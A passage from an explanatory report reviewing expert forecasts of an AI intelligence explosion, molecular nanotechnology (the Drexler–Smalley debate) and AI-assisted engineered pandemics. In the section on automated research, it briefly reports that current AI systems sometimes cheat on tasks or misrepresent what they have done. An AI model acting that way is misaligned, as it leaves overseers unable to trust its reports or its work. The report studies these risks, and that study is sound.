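Treating this as a forecast would be a mistake. If the doublings never stopped, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, and the software would become infinitely good. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible and that r must eventually fall below 1. The result also depends heavily on the gap between λ and β. If that gap were 0.1 instead of 0.39, tenfold acceleration would take about five years and 33 doublings. Software would have to become about ten billion times better along the way, and it might well reach a physical limit first.

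Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these ranges include values below 1, at which there would be no explosion. A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers often duplicate one another's work. This may be partly because computing power was growing quickly in the same years, so that gains from bigger computers were attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias and mention others in the opposite direction, such as the omission of improvements made after a model's initial training.

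### The case against an explosion

François Chollet, an AI researcher whose work the interview study cites as a leading criticism, made a general case against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Chollet argued that intelligence depends on the surroundings, tools and culture in which it develops, so a better brain alone would not achieve much. He also argued that science is already a self-improving system, because each discovery provides tools for the next. The number of scientists has grown hugely, yet Chollet thought science still advances at a roughly constant pace because the problems get harder and large groups are difficult to coordinate.

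If AI research worked like this, r would be far below 1 and millions of extra researchers would make little difference. Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest that AI research has been more productive than that, at least while computing power was growing fast. The disagreement is partly about evidence, so experiments could narrow it. For example, a company could give a research team less computing power and measure how much progress slowed.

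Computing power is the limit that interviewees mentioned most often, in 11 of the 25 interviews, though some thought engineers could get round it. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use the same scarce chips that automated researchers run on. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The limit is much weaker if small experiments can predict what will work at a large scale, but nobody yet knows whether they can.

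Tasks that AI can't do would also slow its self-improvement. Suppose AI did 90% of the work in a research project almost instantly, but people still had to do the other 10% at their usual speed. The project would go only about ten times faster, however many AI systems worked on it. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which an intelligence explosion can happen despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough, but they have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

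The tenfold speed-up would require a year's worth of progress every five weeks, but a large training run can last three months or more. A company could reach that pace only if it made most of its gains without training a new model from scratch, for instance by repeatedly improving an existing one. Data may also be a constraint. Useful text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own practice problems and check the answers, but it can't do this in fields such as biology, where the answers come from laboratories.

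A few rounds of successful self-improvement would not prove the sceptics wrong. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that an AI can become better at improving AI over a limited number of generations without sustained acceleration. The early gains may be easier to achieve than later ones.

### How much AI research is already automated

AI companies have published several measures of their own progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short pieces of code from a chat window into their editors in the early chatbot years. Coding agents later began to write and edit whole files. Claude now writes most of the company's code, but code is only part of research. Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this estimated share rose from 1% in March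 2026 to 26% in August.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to researchers, since the company could have used those chips for experiments. Anthropic's researchers said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably an overestimate.

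Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much faster AI itself is improving, because people who write code four times faster still have to wait for their experiments. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times faster.

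Researchers have not agreed on how to measure progress toward AI that improves itself. The percentage of work automated could be misleading, because a company might automate most of its coding while people still make the few decisions that matter. Current systems are also unreliable. Chan and colleagues note that these systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve in hours or days. Still, Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the point where productivity gains could set off an intelligence explosion.

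*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists several start-ups devoted to self-improving AI, including one called Recursive and another called Ricursive Intelligence. This indicates that some investors will bet money on the idea, but venture capitalists can profit from a small chance of a huge success, so they need not think it likely.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight domain experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Cunningham and colleagues describe this speed-up as a tripling in the growth rate of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with improvements in how efficiently software uses it.

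Eighteen people are too few for much confidence in either median. The low figures also look less plausible than they did, because METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic came little more than a year later, with more than two years left before 2029. That estimate covers only one company and measures progress in general, so the event in the pilot has not happened. But forecasters who thought a threefold acceleration very unlikely would now need a reason to expect the acceleration to stop at twofold.

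In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a far more confident forecast in *Automating AI Research*. He did not expect companies to automate AI research completely during 2026, but thought a model might train its own successor within a year or two, at least in a demonstration with a smaller system. He gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. This differs from the event in the pilot, because an AI could build a successor unaided and still do it no faster than people do now.

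The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, revises its dates every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The date moved partly because new models had performed better and time horizons seemed to be growing faster than previously estimated. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder from reliably completing three-year tasks to reliably completing one-year tasks, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

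The group's latest revision, on 10 November, concerned a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029. After METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, all the group's forecasters said it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, although they doubted that these would change the conclusion.

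These forecasts are less independent than they appear. METR's time horizons come up in the 2025 interviews and in Kokotajlo's revision, and Chan and colleagues use them to suggest that AI could handle months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the November update. If METR's tests exaggerate what AI can do in real laboratories, all of these estimates are probably too early. Projections also depend on how fast the horizon grows. Starting from 40 hours in April 2026, doubling every seven months would bring it to about three months of full-time work by mid-2028, while doubling every four months would bring it to well over a year.

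The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a much larger and more varied group, gives later dates for a broader milestone. In its eighth wave of questions, from April to May 2026, the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. (The panel has been too cautious before, at least on one hard programming benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.)

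| Who answered | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 |
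| Panel's superforecasters, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The last row may be consistent with the others. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, while many other jobs require physical work, so AI could excel at research long before it could do those jobs. But an intelligence explosion would shorten the gap, because millions of automated researchers could work on robots too. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and general intelligence in 2050 must think something will hold up progress for more than twenty years. Compared with Lifland and colleagues, the typical panel member probably expects automated research to arrive later, achieve less, or both.

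### Appeals and selected groups

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that progress might accelerate beyond human control. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement calls the danger "a real risk" but gives no probability, so the signatories' own estimates could range from, say, 5% to near certainty.

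Support for slowing down extends beyond those companies. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These researchers may still disagree widely about when AI will improve itself, and some could doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen at all, since they may want a slower pace because of risks that today's AI already poses.

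People who work on national security also expect rapid progress. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected something like general intelligence within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. Their work gives them reasons to take early dates seriously, but few of them build AI, and their answers are better evidence of what governments may prepare for than of what is technically feasible.

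A February 2026 survey for the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and the study of existential risk, drew 59 responses from the most narrowly selected group of any of these surveys. Its questions set the threshold at 90% of tasks, whereas AI Impacts had asked about every task. The dates by which respondents saw a 50% chance of reaching the threshold varied far less than those in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The easier threshold may explain some of this, because respondents didn't have to guess when machines will master the last and most difficult tasks. But the two surveys also drew on very different people. AI Impacts questioned thousands of researchers with little in common beyond their publications, while many of those at the summit read the same forecasts and work on the same problem.

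## Do scientists think self-replicating nanotechnology is possible, and when?

Scientists have not settled whether molecular manufacturing is possible. Nobody has proved it impossible or built a machine that does it, and several of the dates that enthusiasts gave for a first assembler have already passed. Scientists are more sceptical about tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild. Many specialists doubt that anyone could build them, and even Drexler thinks nobody would have a good reason to.

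Whether machines could position molecules precisely enough to build a wide range of products is a separate question from whether those machines would have to copy themselves. Precise manufacturing that did not rely on free-living, self-copying machines could still produce dangerous weapons, but it would not produce gray goo by accident.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology.

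Smalley's main worry was whether a robot could control enough atoms at once. A chemical bond depends on the positions of all the atoms around it, so a robot that adds one atom to a product also has to control the atoms nearby. In a 1997 interview with Pescovitz (*Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*), he estimated that 10 or 20 nearby atoms matter in a typical reaction. Each can move in three directions, so with 20 atoms the robot has to control 60 separate motions.

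Smalley developed the argument in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001), which described two problems. The "fat fingers" problem was that a robot would need an extra arm for every atom near the reaction. The arms are themselves made of atoms, so they would not fit in the reaction's space, which is about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. The "sticky fingers" problem was that the atom being moved would bond to the robot's fingers, which often could not release it in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental and said such robots would "never" arrive. Finney (2001) posted long extracts to a mailing list under the heading *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, and thought the article had nothing new for readers who already knew Smalley's criticisms.

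Smalley had been more optimistic in 1997, when he described the same two problems but suggested getting around them by putting a catalyst or an enzyme at the end of the robot's finger. "Then I think you can do it," he told Pescovitz.

### Drexler's reply

Drexler answered with an open letter in 2003. That December, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with two letters by Smalley and another by Drexler in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by Baum (2003).

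Drexler said that Smalley had attacked a machine nobody had proposed. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule, not loose atoms, and bring it to a chosen spot on the product. The molecule's atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to one another. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, do precise chemistry without a finger for every atom. Drexler's designs also included ways to release the molecule. In one, a tool inserts a carbon-bearing molecule into the product, twists by 90 degrees to break one bond and then pulls to break the last.

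Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other to it. Researchers have already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose very fine tip can move atoms as well as detect them. If small molecules proved too difficult to handle, ordinary chemistry could supply parts of 10 to 100 atoms, and the machine would only have to assemble them.

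Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that larger building blocks would need even more fingers because they contain more atoms. He then accepted for the sake of argument that an assembler might use something like an enzyme, but said this would limit what it could make. The enzymes we know need water, so they cannot build anything unstable in water. Living things make wood and bone but not steel, copper or crystals of silicon. An assembler that worked without water, he added, would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

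The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, took this letter as agreement that assemblers could use enzyme-like tools. But Smalley thought such machines could make little more than living things already do, far less than the machine in Drexler's book, which could "build almost anything."

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would work more like ordinary factories, with computers, conveyors and positioning arms. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. Holding the reactants in position would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the wrong molecules would never meet, and groups of atoms placed nearby could serve some of the functions of a solvent. Drexler calculated that, with well-chosen reactants, a machine could carry out around a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1.

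In the last letter, Smalley agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but said that most of the time it would be the wrong reaction. Drexler had proposed solving this by choosing different reactants or a different product. Smalley said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of combinations would work.

By the end, Drexler and Smalley disagreed about how many reactions work reliably under mechanical control. If only a few do, the machines could make a few specialised products, but if thousands do, Drexler could be right about most of his other claims. Their letters included no experiments that would settle the question. Ribosomes assemble precise molecules all the time, which counts heavily against Smalley's claim that the problems are fundamental but doesn't show that a machine could build diamond in a vacuum.

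Freitas and Merkle argue that sceptics have the harder task, because a single working design would prove feasibility, while a proof of impossibility has to rule out every possible design. This is a good reason to doubt claims that an assembler is impossible, but it gives little reason to expect one soon, because a design on paper is not yet known to work.

### Would the machines need to copy themselves?

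The original case for self-copying was arithmetic. Smalley's article imagined an assembler that placed up to a billion atoms a second. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one assembler would need

5 × 10²² ÷ 10⁹ = 5 × 10¹³ seconds

or about 1.6 million years, to make a gram of diamond. A trillion assemblers could do it in 50 seconds. If each assembler could build another, a single machine would become a trillion after 40 doublings.

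Drexler later proposed a less alarming way to manufacture in large quantities. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that systems without self-replicating machines would be simpler and more efficient. He explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that researchers had begun to drop small self-replicating machines from their designs more than a decade earlier. The working parts would instead be fixed inside a desktop factory that, like a printer, could not move on its own.

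Drexler had told Smalley that a factory could make more factories, so production could still double repeatedly. But a desktop factory couldn't find its own materials and energy in the wild unless a designer added the equipment to do so, and Drexler saw no commercial or technical reason to add it. He called gray goo an "obsolete distraction", though he accepted that no physical law forbids it.

The argument is more reassuring about accidents than about deliberate misuse, because the terrorists who worried Bostrom would have a reason to do the extra work. Bostrom also thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it. Drexler's main concern was what states and companies would deliberately do with the technology, including making weapons that do not replicate. The guests at the 2008 Oxford conference also worried more about weapons than accidents.

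Others doubted that free-living replicators could exist. Freitas and Merkle quote a scientist named Vogel, who wrote in 2001 that artificial nanosystems would do many useful things, but that a robot able to move about, recognise complex chemical surroundings and replicate would "remain the fabric of dreams". They reply that larger machines already copy themselves or one another. A Japanese factory run by Fujitsu Fanuc used robots to make 1,000 smaller robots a year, and in 2002 engineers built a self-copying machine out of LEGO. These examples show that artificial machines can replicate, but the Japanese robots started with finished robot parts, whereas gray goo would have to start with soil and leaves.

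### What the reviewers concluded

In November 2003, while Drexler and Smalley were still arguing, the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported on a workshop of experts held with the Royal Academy of Engineering. Many of them thought that self-replicating "nanorobots" were "likely to be physically impossible". Some were more concerned that nanotubes and other tiny particles might harm people's health. The summary does not specify how many experts thought nanorobots were likely impossible, and an expert could reject nanorobots without rejecting desktop factories. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) took roughly that position, calling visions of gray goo probably wrong but expressing hope for "radical nanotechnology".

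The most careful review came from the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science. Congress had asked it whether molecular self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules come together by themselves, as water molecules do in an ice crystal. The council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found that self-assembly already worked for many materials and simple devices, but that errors would limit its use for complicated ones.

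If a molecular factory puts one part in a million in the wrong place and nothing corrects the mistake, a device with 1,000 parts will come out perfect 99.9% of the time. With a million parts, the figure falls to 37%, and with ten million, only about one device in 22,000 will have no errors. The factory would have to avoid this as cells and ordinary factories do, by checking and sorting parts along the way or by limiting how the parts can move.

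The committee therefore also considered machines that control where each part goes. It found good evidence that people can work at the scale of single atoms. In one method, researchers cover silicon with a layer of hydrogen one atom thick, then use the tip of a scanning microscope to knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. Other chemicals can then react with the silicon only in the gaps. Scientists working on an Australian quantum computer had used this technique to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to making patterns this fine, but the experiments were slow and very difficult. A factory for large objects would have to work extremely fast, make hardly any errors and waste almost no energy.

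The committee declined to guess whether anyone could achieve all this. It wrote that the speed, error rates and range of reactions such machines might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and reported that most scientists and engineers who work at the nanoscale thought it too early to try. Drexler's calculations used accepted science, but the tools they required did not exist, and someone can know that a structure would be stable without knowing how to build it. The committee compared this kind of work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which engineers eventually built, and with modern studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

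A year later, Battelle Memorial Institute and Foresight Nanotech Institute published a more hopeful document, *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a "roadmap" towards factories that work with atomic precision. It recommended two main routes: improving the scanning tips that move atoms directly, and starting from biology, using DNA frameworks and engineered proteins to build simple molecular machines that could then help to make better ones. The roadmap said that physics-based modelling pointed to revolutionary abilities eventually, but acknowledged "strong differences of opinion" among experts about how fast progress would be.

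Drexler had twice asked Smalley to support an independent review, but the roadmap was not independent. Drexler was one of its editors and technical leaders, and his employer, Nanorex, helped pay for it. Still, dozens of researchers from universities and national laboratories took part in the workshops, which is reasonable evidence that the idea interested people well outside Drexler's circle. We can infer little from their attendance about how many of them expected it to succeed.

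### The dates people gave

Few people have predicted a year for molecular manufacturing. Smalley said in 1997 that there was "no sensible way of telling" how soon the field would take off. When Scott (2005) introduced a debate on the subject in *Nanotechnology*, one question was still whether nanofactories were a few decades away or very much further off.

Those who did give dates were mostly enthusiasts. In a 1993 prediction archived by Elon University, Drexler expected electronic devices to shrink to the size of molecules by around 2015, so that a million of that era's supercomputers could fit in a pocket. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s.

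| Who | What | When | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1993 | A million supercomputers in a pocket | Around 2015 | Missed |
| Joy, 2000 | Breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely" | By 2020 | Missed |
| Smalley, 2001 | Self-replicating mechanical nanobots | Never | Right so far |
| Kurzweil, 2003 | Molecular assembly in wide use against poverty and disease | By the 2020s | Not met, with three years of the decade left |
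| Freitas and Merkle, 2004 | First assembler or nanofactory | 2015–2019 | Missed |
| National Research Council, 2006 | Atomic-scale patterning in industry, if trends continue | About 2046 | Still open |

The last two dates, 2015 and 2019, come from adding 45 years to the dates of two experiments. Researchers first assembled a living amoeba from parts of other amoebas in 1970, and did so again, from more parts, in 1974. The 45 years is the gap Freitas and Merkle noted between the first hand-operated artificial replicator, a set of wooden-block-like pieces demonstrated in 1957, and the first automatic one in 2002. The method is very weak because it assumes that one interval in the history of toy-like machines will repeat in molecular engineering.

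The National Research Council projected how small the features on computer chips could become. The smallest features made in the newest chip factories were then 90 nanometres wide. If that width halved every five years, it would reach about a third of a nanometre, roughly the size of an atom, in 40 years. The committee warned that the trend might not last, because silicon transistors stop working long before they get that small. Even if it did last, the result would be a way to draw very fine patterns, not a machine that can build almost anything.

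How much the missed dates should change anyone's mind depends on what that person expected. Suppose someone in 2004 thought there was a 50% chance that assemblers were feasible, and a 60% chance that one would exist by the end of 2019 if they were. When 2020 arrived without one, the chance of feasibility should have fallen to

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

Someone who thought the idea had a 50% chance of being sound, and expected only a 10% chance of an assembler by then even if it was, should have lowered that 50% to just 47% when none appeared. The missed dates are evidence against the optimists' timetable, but much weaker evidence for Smalley's "never".

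Freitas and Merkle also wrote that the schedule depended far more on money than on technical difficulty. Without a large, well-funded attempt, it is hard to say whether they were wrong about the chemistry or only about the budget. In 2026, Chan and colleagues still described highly scalable atom-by-atom manufacturing as a "potential" technology.

### Could AI bring it forward?

Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could bring such technologies forward by years or decades. Past trends in nanotechnology would then be a poor guide to its future, and its timeline would depend on AI's, which is much disputed.

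AI would probably help most with design. The 2007 roadmap called for better software to model molecular machines, and a large automated workforce could search through huge numbers of reactions to check whether Smalley's list is as short as he thought. But the National Research Council complained that the field had plenty of theory and few experiments. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much if it has to wait for laboratory work and for new supply chains to deliver specialised materials. If a machine is impossible, AI can't change that, though it might establish it sooner.

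### Why nobody has asked lately

There seems to be no large recent survey of experts on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible or when it might arrive. The evidence consists of individual forecasts, mostly by advocates, and some reviews by committees that did not publish how many of their members held each view.

Anyone running a survey would first have to decide who the experts are. Smalley treated the problem as one of chemistry. Drexler said it went beyond chemistry into systems engineering. Freitas and Merkle compared organic chemists who judge nanosystems to the explosives expert who told President Truman in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off. The National Research Council placed the work outside the mainstream of both science and engineering. Chemists and Foresight Institute members would probably give very different answers, and each group could dismiss the other as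 unqualified.

Interest does not seem to have faded mainly because of new evidence against feasibility. The most thorough review left the question open and recommended funding experiments. Smalley had raised a serious doubt about the range of workable reactions, and Drexler had not answered it with experiments, so The New Atlantis (2004) was too generous in claiming that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler.

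Funding politics probably mattered more. Smalley was a leading campaigner for a national nanotechnology programme, and Baum reports that he believed talk of the technology's dangers threatened public support. Smalley ended his last letter by describing a visit to schools near Houston, where nearly half of the 30 best student essays had assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. He wrote that Drexler and those around him had "scared our children". Drexler thought that researchers had been pushed into falsely claiming that molecular manufacturing was impossible because they wanted to distance their work from gray goo. Both accounts suggest that the subject embarrassed scientists who needed grants for more ordinary work, though Drexler had an obvious interest in blaming politics for his critics' doubts.

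Drexler may have reduced interest in the subject when he gave up on gray goo and turned to desktop factories. A desktop factory is a less frightening subject for a survey of catastrophic risks, and its dangers are harder to separate from those of ordinary weapons. The rise of AI may well explain why so few people returned to the subject after the disputes of 2001 to 2006, though it came too late to explain the disputes themselves. Someone who expects superhuman AI first has little reason to forecast nanotechnology separately, because its timing would depend largely on the AI.

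## How likely do specialists think an engineered pandemic is, and how soon?

Scientists already alter viruses, whereas no one has built a molecular assembler, so specialists argue about who could make a dangerous pathogen, whether it would spread and whether anyone would release it. In recent surveys, the typical specialist puts the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people well below 1% a year, but thinks AI could multiply that chance several times by giving more people the necessary skills. The debate about timing is therefore mostly about when those skills will spread beyond trained scientists.

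The surveys are about very different events. Some cover only terrorism, while others include laboratory accidents. An anthrax attack could be a major act of terrorism without starting an epidemic, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person.

### Two surveys of security experts

In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 experts on weapons and national security. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the answers of the 85 who replied. Their median estimate of the chance of a major biological attack by terrorists, with "numerous fatalities", was 10% within five years and 20% within ten. The ten-year mean was 32.6%. Of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question, 32 put the risk at 40% or more, including four at 97% or more, and three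 put it below 4%.

The respondents included former US defence secretaries, a former director of the CIA and two former heads of UN weapons inspections in Iraq. They probably knew more about who might attack than about how hard the weapon would be to make. Lugar and Senator Sam Nunn, one of the respondents, had written the law that paid for securing and destroying Soviet weapons, and Lugar hoped the survey would strengthen such efforts. None of the respondents thought their own country was spending too much on this work. Lugar said the survey was not a scientific poll.

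In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), Booker, Baxter and Scouras found that most later writers ignored the warning. They also noticed a suspicious number of answers between 50% and 59%, which suggests that many people simply wrote 50%, some perhaps to mean that they had no idea. The type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation in the answers, and Lugar had not asked for the reasoning that might have explained the rest.

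Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, credits the experts in Lugar's survey with estimating a 50% chance of some chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Lugar inferred that figure from their separate answers about the four kinds of weapon. Their estimate was highest for dirty bombs.

No attack of the kind Lugar described has happened since. Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictions poor, but that is a little harsh on the typical respondent, who thought there was a 20% chance of a major biological attack within ten years. The lack of an attack is much stronger evidence against the forecasts of the four who were almost certain there would be one. It is also evidence against the forecast of a US government commission led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. In January 2010 the commission repeated its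 warning that a bioterrorist attack that would change life in the world's democracies was highly likely within four years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010) disputed the forecast the following week.

Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, used a more structured approach, the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. Answers are usually anonymous, so a senior or forceful colleague has less influence than in a meeting. At the time, the US government was preparing to assess research that might make pathogens more dangerous. Boddie and colleagues argued that judging the security risks of such research required first estimating how likely bioweapons were to threaten the country and how easily someone could misuse legitimate science. They described this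 kind of assessment as "fraught with uncertainty". A second round of answers can clear up misunderstandings, but it can't provide evidence about terrorists' intentions that none of the experts has.

### The 2025 study of AI and epidemics

Ten years later, language models had made the question more urgent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They were much better qualified on this subject than Lugar's group, though some came from think tanks and workshops devoted to biosecurity and may worry more about such risks than other biologists do.

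Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median was 0.3%. Participants then answered again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the experts' median rose to 1.5%. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% sounds small, but it adds up. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be

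1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 3%

at the lower rate and

1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 14%

at the higher one.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of a group of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The experts' median estimate of the risk in that case was 1.25%, slightly lower than their estimate if AI did well on a test. This is surprising, because a person who can make a virus seems far more dangerous than a computer that can answer questions about making one. Perhaps the experts thought an AI that did well on the test would have many other dangerous abilities. They may also have had only a rough sense that either development would make the risk several times higher.

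The experts estimated that two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario, lowering their median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. First, AI companies would keep their most advanced models private and make it harder for users to get around the models' protections and obtain dangerous help. Second, the law would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The first safeguard depends on every leading developer taking part, since anyone who can download a model can run it without the company's protections.

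### A forecast that was already out of date

The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped write it. The institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to give the test to five teams of virologists. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could match the best team.

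*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median participant, answering only months earlier, did not expect this until after 2030. That forecast was more than five years too late. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second of the thirteen thresholds, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

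When the institute surveyed a different group several months after o3's result, the median for 2028 was still 0.3%, not the 1.5% a year that experts had forecast if a machine passed the test. This was despite a wider definition that also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Some of the new respondents may not have known about the result, or may have expected safeguards to work. Others may have decided, once a machine had passed the test, that the test measured less than people had assumed. People can easily overestimate the risk from a hypothetical machine if they imagine it as generally brilliant and the real one turns out to be good mainly at tests.

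### Breaking the risk into parts

To make the assumptions explicit, Righetti modelled attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model multiplies three estimates: the number of people who could make a virus without being stopped, the share of them who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. Righetti puts the number of capable people at about 89,000 today and the chance of an epidemic at 20% per attack. The resulting risk is 0.15% a year. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the number of capable people would rise to nearly a million and the yearly risk to about 1%.

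Righetti's weakest assumption is that fewer than one capable person in a million would try in any year, because there are hardly any cases from which to estimate the figure. The 90% range for today's risk therefore spans a factor of 70, from 0.02% to 1.4%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it. Their agreement is only modest support, because they could see Righetti's figures when they made their own estimates.

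| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Major biological attack by terrorists | About 2% |
| Institute's experts, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 dead | 0.3% |
| The same, if AI matches top virologists on the test | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 dead | 1.5% |
| Righetti, 2025 | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.15% |
| The same, if AI helps with laboratory work and planning | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 1% |

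The figure in the first row is the median ten-year estimate of 20%, spread evenly over the decade. It is the highest in the table partly because it includes smaller disasters than the other rows do, such as an attack that kills a few hundred people.

The 2022 tournament offers a hint about how the risk might change over the century, which is hard to tell from the figures above. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the tournament's biorisk experts gave an engineered pathogen an 8% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity by 2050 and a 10.25% chance by 2100. They apparently expected most of the danger to come before 2050, perhaps because they thought defences would eventually catch up.

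### The case for low estimates

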